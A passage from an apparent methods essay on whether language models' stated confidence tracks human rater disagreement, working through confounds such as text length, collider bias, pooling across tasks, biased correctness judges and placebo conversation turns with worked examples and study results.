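where $u$ is the original uncertainty, $\hat u(\ell)$ is the uncertainty predicted from length $\ell$, and $\hat q(\ell)$ is the predicted quality. Quality has a minus sign because better answers should have lower uncertainty. The adjusted scores were generally better at ranking answers by quality than the original ones, including scores that had already been averaged over the number of tokens.

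A similar adjustment for ambiguity would need an independent estimate of how ambiguity grows with length. Disagreement among three raters can't provide that estimate, because raters may also make more careless mistakes as length increases. Asking raters to explain their labels, and later to check them, might separate ambiguity from carelessness.

### Keeping only the correct answers

A researcher who looks only at items the model got right, to rule out the model's own errors, can create a correlation that is absent from the full set of items.

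Correctness is a collider, Cinelli and colleagues' term for a common effect of two causes. They use an example from epidemiology to show the danger of controlling for a collider. Babies of smokers die more often than babies of non-smokers, but among babies with low birth weight the pattern reverses. If a low-weight baby's mother didn't smoke, something else must have caused the low weight, such as malnutrition or a birth defect, and that may be more dangerous than smoking. The reversal therefore doesn't necessarily mean that smoking protects these babies.

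The same can happen with graded items. Imagine a model that states 90% confidence on texts with familiar words and 70% on texts with unfamiliar ones, and ignores ambiguity completely. Ambiguity and unfamiliar words each make it more likely to be wrong. With 100 items of each kind, its correct answers might be distributed as follows:

| | Familiar words (90% confidence) | Unfamiliar words (70% confidence) |
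|---|---|---|
| Clear items | 95 correct | 60 correct |
| Ambiguous items | 60 correct | 25 correct |

Over all 400 items, average confidence is 80% on both clear and ambiguous items. But among the correct answers, it is 82.3% on clear items and 84.1% on ambiguous ones. An ambiguous item that the model got right probably had familiar words, because the model got few items right that were ambiguous and also had unfamiliar words. Among the wrong answers the difference is larger, 72.2% on clear items and 77.0% on ambiguous ones.

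In this example, selection makes the model look slightly more confident on ambiguous items, so it would hide some real tracking. With other error rates, the bias among correct answers could be in the opposite direction. Comparing split and unanimous items that the model is equally likely to get wrong can also hide tracking, because a unanimous item can match a split one only if something else makes it hard, and that may lower the model's confidence too. So the model may have detected the ambiguity even if its confidence is no lower on the split items.

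### Pooling several tasks

A correlation can also appear when researchers combine tasks, even if it is absent within each task. Suppose a model grades 100 items in an easy task and states 95% confidence on all of them, and raters split on five. In a harder task, it states 75% confidence on all 100 items, and raters split on 25. Confidence never changes within either task, so it can't be related to disagreement there. Across both tasks, however, average confidence is 86.2% on unanimous items and 78.3% on split ones, and the correlation between confidence and disagreement is −0.28.

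The model's confidence in this example reflects that one task is harder. That may be useful, but it doesn't show which items within a task are ambiguous. In Burleigh's results, pooling the seven criteria can explain at most about a third of Claude Haiku's confidence gap.

Ghosh and colleagues found almost no correlation between stated confidence and their probe's output when they pooled several combinations of a model and a question set. After they rescaled each measure to match accuracy, separately within each combination, the pooled correlation rose to 0.83. Rescaling made both measures high where questions were easy and low where they were hard, so the new correlation mostly reflected differences in difficulty between the combinations.

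Pooling had a similar effect on associations with surface features. Ghosh and colleagues classified questions by whether stated confidence and agreement across samples were each high or low. Over the whole dataset, these categories were strongly associated with whether a question contained digits or named several entities, but the association was not significant within any single combination. This is consistent with digits and entities only indicating which question set an item came from. But each combination had at most 100 test questions, so the tests could easily have missed a modest association.

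Models also differ in how much confidence they usually state. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on identifying a young author's work. Their average stated confidence ranged from 62 to 88, so confidence was a much better guide to which model had answered than to whether the answer was right. The correlation between confidence and correctness was practically zero within GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4, and weakly positive (0.12) within Claude Fable 5.

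If every model judges the same items, pooling the models will usually hide a relationship between confidence and human disagreement, because each item has the same disagreement score for every model and the differences in confidence between models only add noise. But if a cautious model judges a more contested set of items than a confident one, pooling can create a relationship. Researchers can avoid both problems by calculating the correlation within each combination of model and task and averaging the results, or by giving each combination its own baseline in a regression.

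### When the yardstick has the same bias

A shared cause can also distort the scores that researchers use to decide which confidence measure is best. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem in question answering, where researchers usually rank confidence measures by their AUROC for correctness. These scores depend on a program to decide which answers are right, and it makes mistakes.

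Mistakes that are unrelated to the confidence measure do limited damage. Let $A$ be the AUROC with perfect labels. Let $u$ be the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and $v$ the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong. Santilli and colleagues' formula for the measured AUROC simplifies to

$$\hat A=\tfrac12+(u+v-1)\left(A-\tfrac12\right)$$

If 90% of the labels of each kind are accurate, an AUROC of 0.80 falls to 0.74 and one of 0.70 falls to 0.66. Label errors shrink every measure's distance from 0.5 by the same factor, so the ranking of the measures stays the same, apart from chance variation in small samples. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) independently reports a similar result for labels flipped at random.

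The formula also gives the rate of random errors in the majority labels that would explain the lower AUROCs on Burleigh's split decisions, assuming confidence is equally informative on split and unanimous decisions. The rate is about a third for Claude Haiku and GPT Nano. For Gemini Lite it is 47%, which would make the labels little better than coin tosses.

Mistakes that depend on the same feature as the confidence measure are more harmful. Suppose there are 100 right and 100 wrong answers, half of each group is long, and the confidence measure uses only length, rating long answers as less certain. Length contains no information about correctness here, so the true AUROC is 0.5. If the program wrongly rejects 20 of the 50 long answers that are right, the measured AUROC rises to 0.60, because the confidence measure and the program's mistakes both depend on length.

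Santilli and colleagues found that many common measures have this bias. One simple measure of uncertainty multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. Each probability is below 1, so longer answers look less certain. Many programs for judging correctness also penalize long answers. One of them, ROUGE-L F1, scores how much an answer overlaps with a reference and lowers the score for extra words. If the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris", the score is only 0.29. Researchers often require a score of 0.5 to count an answer as correct, so this correct answer would be marked wrong.

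Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods against seven ways of judging correctness, including word overlap, similarity between numerical representations of the texts, and language models acting as judges. They used four sets of factual questions and four models from the Falcon, Qwen and Mistral families, each with about seven billion parameters. The ranking of the uncertainty methods changed depending on how correctness was judged.

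The clearest sign of bias came from two baselines that only counted the tokens or characters in an answer. They competed well with real uncertainty methods under judging methods based on word overlap or text similarity, but came last under model judges.

To compare the judging methods, Santilli and colleagues had four people check each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B against the reference answers. The model judges agreed with these people best, which supports the low ranking of plain length. A version of word overlap that ignores extra words came next. When all four people agreed on whether an answer was correct, ROUGE-L F1 scores fell as answers grew longer, but scores from the judge model AlignScore did not.

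Model judges may not solve the problem completely. Ielanskyi and colleagues compared 14 measures on question-answering data and averaged over several model judges. Answer length still finished in the top three in 31% of cases, more than the 21% expected if the rankings were random. The judges may be biased against long answers, but length can also be a real sign of error, since a model that doesn't know an answer may ramble. The ranking alone isn't enough to separate these explanations. When Ielanskyi and colleagues chose whichever judging method ranked length highest, length reached the top three in 56% of cases.

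These experiments concern the length of the model's own answer and did not test stated confidence. Santilli and colleagues hypothesize that vocabulary or writing style might create a similar shared bias when a model judge evaluates confidence stated in words.

The argument still applies to comparisons with human judgment, which measure ambiguity by disagreement among raters. If raters make careless mistakes at random, a model's confidence looks less sensitive to ambiguity than it is. If they make more of these mistakes on long texts, and the model is less confident on long texts, its confidence looks more sensitive than it is. In the opening example, every conversation was clear. Suppose half of them are long, and the model states one confidence for short conversations and a lower one for long conversations. Its confidence would then distinguish unanimous items from split ones with an AUROC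 of 0.67.

### A test of surface features in 14 annotation studies

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* directly tests whether surface features predict disagreement. Its three researchers, doctoral students trained in political science, took 100 texts from each of 14 published studies. They and 13 language models labelled the texts independently, using the same written instructions. In one study, they had to decide whether a passage treated climate change as a security threat.

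The researchers set aside one human coder at a time. They called a text clear if the other two agreed on its label and ambiguous if they didn't, and then compared the models with the coder they had set aside. They also measured disagreement among the models by $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of models that answered yes. This is zero when all 13 agree, 0.26 when two dissent, and at most 0.5. The studies fall into two groups of seven, according to how well the human coders agreed overall:

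| | Studies with higher human agreement | Studies with lower human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Models' agreement with the third coder, clear texts | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Models' agreement with the third coder, ambiguous texts | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Disagreement among models, humans unanimous | 0.075 | 0.085 |
| Disagreement among models, humans split | 0.250 | 0.239 |

People and models had trouble with the same texts. For the models, though, this trouble was measured as disagreement between them, not as stated confidence, so thirteen models can disagree about a text even when each reports 95% confidence.

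The researchers ran two regressions to find out what made the texts difficult, one predicting disagreement among the human coders and one predicting disagreement among the models. Both used the same six features: length, rare words, hedges such as "might" or "perhaps", pronouns with more than one possible referent, negations, and defects such as misspellings or incomplete sentences. Each study had its own baseline, so pooling the data could not create a correlation from differences between the 14 tasks.

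The only statistically significant relationship of the twelve was that people disagreed more on longer texts. The estimated effect of length on disagreement among models was also positive, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Length can be a shared cause only if it affects disagreement among both people and models, and the regressions confirm this only for people. Length may still affect models, because a non-significant estimate is compatible with a real effect. In a separate analysis that varied the prompts, models agreed less with the human coders on longer texts.

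The weak results for the other features make it less likely that any of them explains why people and models struggled with the same texts. But the measures are crude, since a program that counts pronouns with several candidate referents will flag many sentences that no reader finds confusing. The problem of unreliable controls applies here too. The regressions also left out topic and overlap with the coding instructions. The researchers suspect that difficulty depends on how a text relates to the particular coding rule, which general text features don't capture. For example, a coder may have to decide whether polite thanks in a parliamentary speech count as emotional language.

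One experiment supports this suspicion. The researchers wrote clearer instructions for a study about the domestic politics of foreign adversaries and relabelled the same 100 texts. Chance-corrected agreement among the three researchers rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Because the texts were the same, their length could not explain the increase.

But the three coders had written the new instructions themselves and had already seen the texts. A test with paid online workers avoided this problem by randomly assigning different people to the old or new instructions. On 20 of the texts, disagreement among the workers was 0.13 lower under the new instructions, on the same scale from 0 to 0.5. Much of the original disagreement therefore came from unclear rules. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the human coders under the new instructions, although two small ones, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B,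 agreed less.

These experiments come closest to measuring a single model's confidence in a test where seven open models each labelled every text ten times, with some randomness. GPT-OSS-20B changed its label at least once on 41% of the texts the human coders disagreed on and on 11% of the texts they agreed on. Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B were also significantly less consistent on the texts the coders disagreed on. For the other four models, including both versions of Gemma 3, the difference was small and could have been due to chance.

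## Length of the question, the conversation and the answer

In the tutoring example, the student may write long replies, the chatbot may ask many questions, and the grading model may write a long justification before it states its confidence. The replies and questions exist before anyone grades them, so their length and number could affect both the grading model and the human raters. The model's justification can't affect raters who never see it, so if the model writes more about items that people find hard, something about those items is probably difficult for both the model and people.

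### Length of the question or text

A long text can contain more conflicting evidence, as Burleigh notes, and it can also make the sentence that settles the answer harder to find. Either could make a model less confident and the judgment harder for people. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared people with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Both chose the most plausible explanation for a set of observations. The correlation between item length and people's response time was 0.669.

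If length were as closely related to response time in Burleigh's grading data, it would need a correlation of about −0.64 with Claude Haiku's confidence to fully explain the relationship between that confidence and the raters' response times. A link between length and human response time is therefore realistic, but there is much less support for a link between length and the model's confidence.

In *GreekMMLU*, Zhang, Konomi and colleagues (2026) measured the correlation between question length in characters and model confidence on multiple-choice questions from Greek school, university and professional exams. It was close to zero for Llama-Krikri-8B, a model adapted to Greek, and for general models such as Llama-3.1-70B. They conclude that superficial properties of the prompt do not drive the models' uncertainty.

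That conclusion is too broad for this test, which measured token-probability confidence rather than stated confidence. The software compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the answer options.

The mix of questions could also have hidden an effect of length on confidence. Secondary-school questions averaged 747 characters, because many came with a reading passage, while questions at the other levels averaged between 67 and 107. The models were generally more accurate on school questions than on university and professional ones. If long questions lower confidence but also tend to be easier, the two effects can cancel out when all questions are pooled. Calculating the correlation within each subject would show whether that happened.

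Length doesn't always make people disagree, either. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, annotators rated texts of 100 to 6,000 characters from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). They rated longer texts as somewhat more subjective, with a correlation of 0.289 for length in characters and 0.367 for length in sentences. But length was almost unrelated to how much their ratings differed or how sure they said they were.

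In interviews, the annotators named text length as a main cause of their uncertainty, but their confidence ratings did not show this. The scale had only three levels, so it may have missed small differences. The researchers also left out texts over 6,000 characters, partly because a reader might forget the beginning, so the dataset can't be used to tell how very long texts affect confidence.

The correlation between length and rated subjectivity varied by genre, from −0.005 for news to 0.666 for legal texts. The legal estimate is imprecise because it comes from only ten texts, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.91. Still, the near-zero correlation for 150 news articles suggests that some of the overall correlation comes from differences between genres.

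These results differ from those of the 14 annotation studies in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, where people disagreed more on longer texts. The kind of judgment may explain the difference. A coder who must say whether a text contains something can miss it more easily in a longer text, whereas an overall rating of tone doesn't depend on finding one passage. Grading against a rubric is more like the first task, because a student may show understanding in a single sentence, so length could well matter there.

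Longer math problems can be harder for people. *How Hard is Math?* (Helzerman, Wilson and McLeman, 2026) used two collections of competition problems with expert difficulty ratings. In the Omni-MATH collection, problem length alone explained about 10% of the variation in the ratings (a correlation of about 0.32). In the HARP collection, adding problem length did not improve a prediction based on the models' solutions.

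### Extra turns with and without information

More turns usually mean more text, but they also change the conversation's content. In Burleigh's data, a fourth turn suggests that the student's first three answers were incomplete, and a model could lower its confidence for that reason. A researcher can add placebo turns to test the effect of turns alone.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, used two guessing games: a version of Twenty Questions and a game that asked for the name of a city. They first had one language model give hints about a secret answer while another guessed. They kept only the games in which the guesser found the answer and judged that no other answer fitted. They then showed these fixed conversations to four open models, Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion.

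Suppose the secret city is Bogor in Indonesia. The model first sees that the city is in Asia, is inland and has a tropical climate. It makes a guess, and the researchers measure its confidence in that guess as the baseline. In the second condition, the model also sees an informative hint, that the city is in Southeast Asia. In the third, a placebo turn replaces that hint: "Are there roads in the city?" "Yes." The model guesses again in both of these conditions, and the researchers measure its confidence in the new guess.

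If confidence depends on information, it should rise after the hint and stay the same after the placebo. If it depends on the number of turns, it should change by a similar amount after both.

Zhang and colleagues measured confidence in five ways. For the first two, they asked the model for a number from 0 to 100, either immediately or after it had reasoned step by step. The third was how often repeated answers agreed. For the fourth, P(True), they showed the model its own answer and recorded the probability it assigned to "True" when the choices were "True" and "False". For the fifth, P(Sufficient), they instead asked whether the information was enough to conclude that the answer was the only correct one.

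With four models, two games and five measures, there were 40 comparisons. The informative hint changed confidence significantly in 27 of them and the placebo in 18. If placebos had no effect, only about two of the 40 would be significant by chance at the 5% level. So irrelevant turns do affect confidence measures. But these counts include both rises and falls, and they say nothing about the size of the changes. Averaging the published results over the four models gives these changes from the baseline, in percentage points:

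| Confidence measure | Twenty Questions, placebo | Twenty Questions, hint | City game, placebo | City game, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number stated immediately | −1.9 | +2.6 | −0.1 | +2.4 |
| Number stated after reasoning | −0.7 | +3.4 | −0.2 | +5.7 |
| Agreement across samples | +0.8 | +1.7 | −1.8 | +9.8 |
| P(True) | −3.9 | +0.5 | +5.6 | +14.1 |
| P(Sufficient) | −3.9 | +12.5 | −10.7 | +3.6 |

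### What happened to stated confidence

Two ways of asking, four models and two games give 16 comparisons for stated confidence. The placebo lowered confidence in nine of them and raised it in seven, with an average change of −0.7 points. The hint raised it in 13 and lowered it in three, with an average change of +3.5 points. In these games, stated confidence responded more to information than to the extra turn.

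Stated confidence fell after a hint in three cases, all when the model stated a number immediately. The largest fall was in the city game, where Qwen2.5-7B's average confidence dropped from 68.9 to 59.6. A hint should usually make the answer easier to identify, though a fall isn't always a mistake, because a new clue can rule out the model's earlier guess. When the same model reasoned first, its confidence rose by 4 points after the hint. Every model stated higher confidence after a hint when it reasoned first.

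Zhang and colleagues' results give only limited support to their claim that verbalized confidence in particular can rise simply because a conversation has continued. Confidence rose significantly after a placebo in just one of the 16 comparisons, where the confidence that Qwen2.5-72B stated immediately in Twenty Questions went up by 3.4 points. In the city game, the same model's confidence fell by 3.3 points when stated immediately and by 4.8 after reasoning. The effect of a placebo seems to depend on the model and the game, with no general tendency for confidence to rise or fall.

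This makes it less likely that the number of turns alone explains Burleigh's results. Any two graded conversations differ by at most three turns. At the average placebo effect, three extra turns would lower stated confidence by about 2 points, much less than Claude Haiku's 7.6-point gap between unanimous and split decisions. The comparison is rough because grading differs from guessing and the models were different. However, one placebo lowered Qwen2.5-7B's immediately stated confidence by 5.3 points in Twenty Questions, and an effect of that size could produce the whole gap if it accumulated from turn to turn.

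The experiment also tests the effect of extra turns more than the effect of length, because a placebo adds only about a dozen words, whereas a student's rambling reply could add hundreds. A pointless question about roads may itself seem informative, because a helpful partner who still had useful hints would probably give one.

The overall level of stated confidence was poor evidence that these models recognized ambiguity. Stated confidence can rise a little with each clue and still be far too high for a question with so many possible answers. Averaged over all turns, the models named the right city only 13% to 19% of the time, because the early clues fit many cities, but their average stated confidence at the baseline was between 69% and 88%.

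### Narrowing the possibilities or helping the model remember

Zhang and colleagues also used two sets of quiz questions whose clues all describe one answer. In one question, the clues to a musician's surname, Coltrane, move from obscure arrangements to the album *Giant Steps*. Each question has one right answer from the start, so a later clue mainly makes that answer easier to recall, whereas a later clue in the guessing games rules out answers that were still possible. Comparing the quiz questions with the guessing games helps separate missing knowledge from ambiguity.

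Kendall's τ measured how steadily confidence rose during each conversation. It is the share of pairs of turns in which the later turn has higher confidence, minus the share in which the later turn has lower confidence. A τ of 1 means that confidence rose at every turn, and 0 means that there was no overall trend.

When Llama 3.1-8B stated a number immediately, τ was above 0.5 on both sets of quiz questions but slightly negative in both guessing games. For Llama 3.1-70B, τ was about 0.45 on the quizzes and 0.17 in the games. The number of turns increased in both kinds of conversation, so turn count alone can't explain the difference. These two models raised their stated confidence much more reliably when a clue helped them recall an answer than when it reduced the number of possible answers.

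Qwen2.5-72B was more consistent, with a τ of 0.68 in Twenty Questions, 0.53 in the city game and just over 0.7 on the quizzes. Most of the difference also disappeared when Llama 3.1-8B reasoned first. The comparison is imperfect because the last clues in quiz questions often give the answer away, but it suggests that a model's stated confidence can respond more to gaps in its knowledge than to ambiguity.

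### Asking whether an answer is true or whether the evidence is sufficient

P(True) was more vulnerable to placebos in the city game. Placebos raised it by 11.8 points for Llama 3.1-8B and 14.6 for Qwen2.5-72B, but did not raise it for the other two models. For Llama 3.1-8B, the placebo raised it slightly more than the real hint did. In Twenty Questions, the average effect of a placebo on P(True) was negative, so longer conversations do not always raise it.

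P(Sufficient) usually rose after hints and fell after placebos. In the city game, its average for Llama 3.1-70B was 14.27 at baseline, 27.58 after a hint and 2.97 after a placebo. Zhang and colleagues interpret the drop after placebos as confirmation that P(Sufficient) tracks evidence rather than the number of turns.

However, a placebo removes no evidence. If three clues give a 14% chance that only one city fits, the same three clues plus a remark about roads should still give 14%. By Zhang and colleagues' own standard, the placebo should have caused almost no change. The 11-point fall means that P(Sufficient) distinguished useful exchanges from useless ones, but also that padding lowered it. If people disagreed more on padded conversations for some other reason, the padding would create a correlation between their disagreement and P(Sufficient).

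P(Sufficient) was also unreliable for at least one model. For Qwen2.5-72B in the city game, it fell by 11.8 points after a placebo and by 13.0 points after a real hint.

P(Sufficient) has one advantage for studying ambiguity. If a model makes a lucky guess at a city from three vague clues, a perfect judge of correctness would give that guess high confidence, but P(Sufficient) should stay low because the clues still fit other cities. For grading, a similar question might be whether the conversation contains enough evidence to rule out the other grade.

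### The same clues in one message

Zhang and colleagues also compared each conversation with a short, single-message summary of the same clues, to test the effect of format while keeping the information roughly constant. Accuracy differed between the two versions by less than one percentage point on average.

Stated confidence changed much more. In the city game, Llama 3.1-8B's immediate number averaged 87.3 for conversations and 72.8 for summaries. Llama 3.1-70B's rose instead, from 80.6 to 87.7. Both shifts are larger than most of the changes after a hint. Stated confidence can therefore differ between long conversations and short texts even when the model has the same information and is about equally accurate.

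P(Sufficient) was lower for summaries. In Twenty Questions, it fell from 63.1 to 13.2 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 34.8 to 15.3 for Llama 3.1-70B. A summary might omit a detail that ruled out other answers, but accuracy was stable, so this probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

All four models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle irrelevant turns differently. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) proposes measuring calibration error separately at each turn. This would show whether a model becomes more overconfident as a conversation continues, but not whether length or information is the cause, because an ordinary turn adds both. Answering Burleigh's question requires a placebo test of newer models on graded conversations.

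### Length of the model's reasoning

A model might state lower confidence because it has just written several pages of reasoning full of second thoughts. The reasoning may also be long because the problem is difficult for the model, in which case the length is a sign of uncertainty.

Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, tested whether short reasoning predicts a correct answer. They used six reasoning models built from Qwen2.5, ten sets of questions and three ways of asking a model to state its confidence. On average, reasoning length predicted correctness almost as well as stated confidence, with AUROCs within two or three percentage points. In the original models, before training on reasoning, length was a much weaker predictor.

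Stated confidence and reasoning length were only loosely correlated, and among answers with the same stated confidence, length still helped to show which ones were right. Devic and colleagues put both measures on a common scale and added them together. For the four larger models, this combination had the best AUROC in 110 of 120 tests. Some of the gain may come from breaking ties, because stated confidence takes few values while reasoning length takes many.

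Devic and colleagues then tested whether problem difficulty explained the relationship. Harder problems may need more steps and also cause more errors, so length could predict correctness only because it reflects difficulty. They gave one model, OpenThinker2-32B, 10,000 mathematics problems that GPT-4o had sorted by difficulty, and calculated AUROC separately at each level. Both reasoning length and stated confidence still predicted correctness better than chance, but they were less informative on the hardest problems, where the model was often wrong.

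This rules out difficulty as a complete explanation only if GPT-4o's levels measure difficulty well. Some problems within a level may be much harder for a model than GPT-4o's rating suggests. The levels also don't measure what people find hard, and Devic and colleagues did not compare reasoning length with human judgments.

The training method could also create a link between length and errors. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. The original version divides each answer's reward or penalty by its length, so training penalizes each token less in a long wrong answer than in a short one, and rewards each token more in a short correct answer than in a long one. For example, a penalty of 1 comes to 0.01 per token in a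 100-token answer but only 0.001 per token in a 1,000-token answer.

A variant called Dr. GRPO removes this division. Devic and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each method and measured AUROC for correctness, averaged over ten sets of questions:

| Predictor of correctness | Before training | After GRPO | After Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning length | 0.558 | 0.585 | 0.591 |
| Stated confidence | 0.618 | 0.559 | 0.569 |

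Length became slightly more informative even without the bias, so the bias is not necessary for the effect. But the increase under Dr. GRPO was only 0.033, and almost half of it came from one set of trivia questions. Stated confidence became less informative in this experiment, although it became more informative in most of the other reasoning models that Devic and colleagues tested.

Devic and colleagues found a better explanation in what they call "forking tokens", such as "maybe", "wait" and "alternatively". At these points, the model assigns substantial probability to several possible next words, so the reasoning could easily have gone another way. For OpenThinker2-32B, counting the 50 most uncertain of these tokens gave an average AUROC of 0.738, compared with 0.728 for total length. Long reasoning seems to be informative largely because it contains more of these tokens.

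An ambiguous reply may make a model consider several interpretations, and the longer reasoning may then lower its stated confidence. If so, reasoning length is a mediator, and a researcher could vary how long the same model reasons about the same items, rather than control for length, and record how its stated confidence changes.

The length of an ordinary response is less useful than the length of a reasoning trace for telling correct answers from incorrect ones. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) gave 169 radiology questions to 34 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the models saw only the question, the median response was 280 tokens for correct answers and 256 for incorrect ones. When they also received a report with relevant medical evidence, the medians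 were 660 and 668. Neither difference was large enough to be useful.

That analysis pools models that differ in how much they write. If accurate models tend to write more, pooling them could hide a tendency for each model to write more when it is wrong. The pooled result still shows that a user can't judge an unfamiliar model's answer by its length.

### Reasoning length and human difficulty

If a model reasons longer on harder items, the length of its reasoning may also correspond to how long people take. The study of abductive reasoning tested this after removing the effect of item length from both reasoning length and human response time. GPT-OSS-120B still used more reasoning tokens on items that took people longer (p < 0.001), so reading time alone can't explain the relationship. Restricting the analysis to correct answers made no significant difference.

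*Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) compared the same two measures on dilemmas about content moderation. It attributes their relationship to task difficulty, which increases effort in both people and models, and notes that a correlation does not show that people and models reason in the same way. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for puzzles. From the easiest level to the one labelled hard for humans, average output rose from roughly 4,000–11,000 tokens to 20,000–61,000, depending on the model, and GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 5.7%.

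The match does not always hold. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) used 50 items based on invented words and found no consistent relationship between the number of reasoning tokens and people's response times.

Mathematics problems show more clearly that difficulty for humans and difficulty for models can differ. Helzerman and colleagues tested six models, none of them trained to reason at length. The length of a model's solution explained 17.5% of the variation in experts' difficulty ratings on HARP and 6.4% on Omni-MATH. They then collected 360 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, all from the top three difficulty levels in their data. The correlation with the difficulty ratings, in absolute value, was 0.80 for human scores and below 0.10 for solution length. The lowest token probability in a solution, another possible sign of model uncertainty, tracked the ratings no better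 than length did.

Human scores followed the ratings closely even within this narrow range of difficulty, which can weaken a correlation. The models' accuracy hardly changed across the three levels. The length of their solutions was also largely unrelated to human difficulty, as we would expect if length follows what is hard for the model. None of these comparisons measured stated confidence, so they can't show whether it would follow human difficulty or model difficulty when the two differ.

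### Long explanations make people more confident

Answer length can influence people's judgments when they read the model's explanation. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a question and a model's answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered the multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o answered the trivia questions.

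In the experiment on length, 179 participants saw one of three kinds of response. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. The third kind had a median of nine words and contained only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Steyvers and colleagues also varied whether the response expressed low, medium or high confidence. Each participant saw each question only once, but different participants saw it with different kinds of response.

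People were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer. The comparison between long and short explanations had a Bayes factor of 25, so the data were 25 times as probable if length had an effect as if it had none. The factor was above 100 for short explanations compared with the nine-word responses.

The extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 was moderate evidence for no difference. The models' token-probability confidence had an AUROC of about 0.75 or higher on the same kinds of question, so the token probabilities contained information about which answers were right that the explanations did not convey.

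People's confidence in a model's answer is different from how hard they find the item, but the two are difficult to separate if raters see the model's explanation before they judge. A long explanation could make a contested item seem settled, and raters might then agree more often or report higher confidence. A study of whether a model's stated confidence tracks how hard people find an item should therefore collect the human judgments before showing raters the model's answer.

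## Vocabulary, topic and the scoring rubric

Two student replies of the same length can still differ in wording or topic. One student may write "the angles are equal" and another "I think the angles might be equal", or one reply may be about triangles and the other about quadratic equations. Such differences can affect both a model's confidence and the agreement between human raters, so they could explain the link between the two.

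Topic is the simplest case, because mixing topics has the same effect as pooling an easy task with a harder one. If a model is less confident on every geometry item and teachers disagree more about geometry, its confidence will be lower on split items.

The type of question can have a similar effect. On a yes-or-no question, a model that guesses is right half the time, and two people who guess agree half the time. On an open question, both rates are close to zero. In a dataset that mixes the two types, people can therefore agree most where the model does best, even if ambiguity affects neither their agreement nor the model's accuracy.

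Texts on the same topic can differ in their use of rare terms and hedges. An unfamiliar technical word may slow a rater down and make a model less certain, and words such as "might" and "maybe" may lower a model's confidence wherever they appear. But hedges are more than a surface feature. If a student writes that the angles might be equal, a grader has reason to doubt that she knows they are.

The direct evidence on rare words and hedges is weak. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* found in its regressions that neither significantly predicted disagreement, although most of the estimated effects had the same sign for people and models. Weak shared causes would produce that pattern, but so could chance.

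### Predicting a model's errors from the question alone

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) uses a text-only baseline to measure how well a question's text predicts whether a model will answer it correctly. This baseline doesn't need a list of suspect features.

Seo and colleagues had LLaMA-3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, answer several sets of factual questions, and recorded which answers were right. They then passed each question through Sentence-BERT, an encoder that turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. This encoder has only 22.7 million parameters and stores few facts. They trained a small network to predict from these lists whether LLaMA had answered correctly, and called the resulting score the Approximate Question-side Effect.

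The network learned from LLaMA's results on other questions, so it could learn which kinds of question LLaMA tends to get wrong. It never received LLaMA's internal activations or LLaMA's answer to the question it was judging. Its AUROC was 0.83 on ParaRel, a set of simple questions about facts such as a person's field of work, and between 0.67 and 0.70 on the other five sets.

Topic explains much of the ParaRel result. LLaMA answered nearly everything correctly in some topics and almost nothing in others. Incomplete answer keys contributed to this. For example, the key to a question about Daniel Bernoulli's field accepts only "physics", although he was also a mathematician. If many questions about people's fields have this fault, a predictor can learn that LLaMA's answers to them tend to be marked wrong.

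Accuracy also varied with question type. On Mintaka, a question set written by crowd workers, LLaMA correctly answered 73% of yes-or-no questions but only 40% of those with numeric answers.

Seo and colleagues then made these shortcuts harder to use. For ParaRel and for Explain, a set of requests to explain a person, place or work, they trained the predictor on some topics and tested it on others. For Mintaka they also removed the yes-or-no and number questions. They repeated the analysis with the larger LLaMA-3-70B:

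| Question set | 8B model, original | 8B model, shortcuts reduced | 70B model, original | 70B model, shortcuts reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Mintaka | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Explain | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.58 |

A fourth set, HotpotQA, includes questions that offer two options. Without them, the AUROC for the 8B model fell from about 0.70 to 0.55.

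Most of the baseline's success on ParaRel therefore came from differences in how well LLaMA does on each topic. More of its success remained on Mintaka and Explain. Some features of a question may predict errors in any topic. For example, the answer to "How old is Barack Obama?" changes every year, so the question is hard for a model trained on older text.

### Estimating what the text cannot explain

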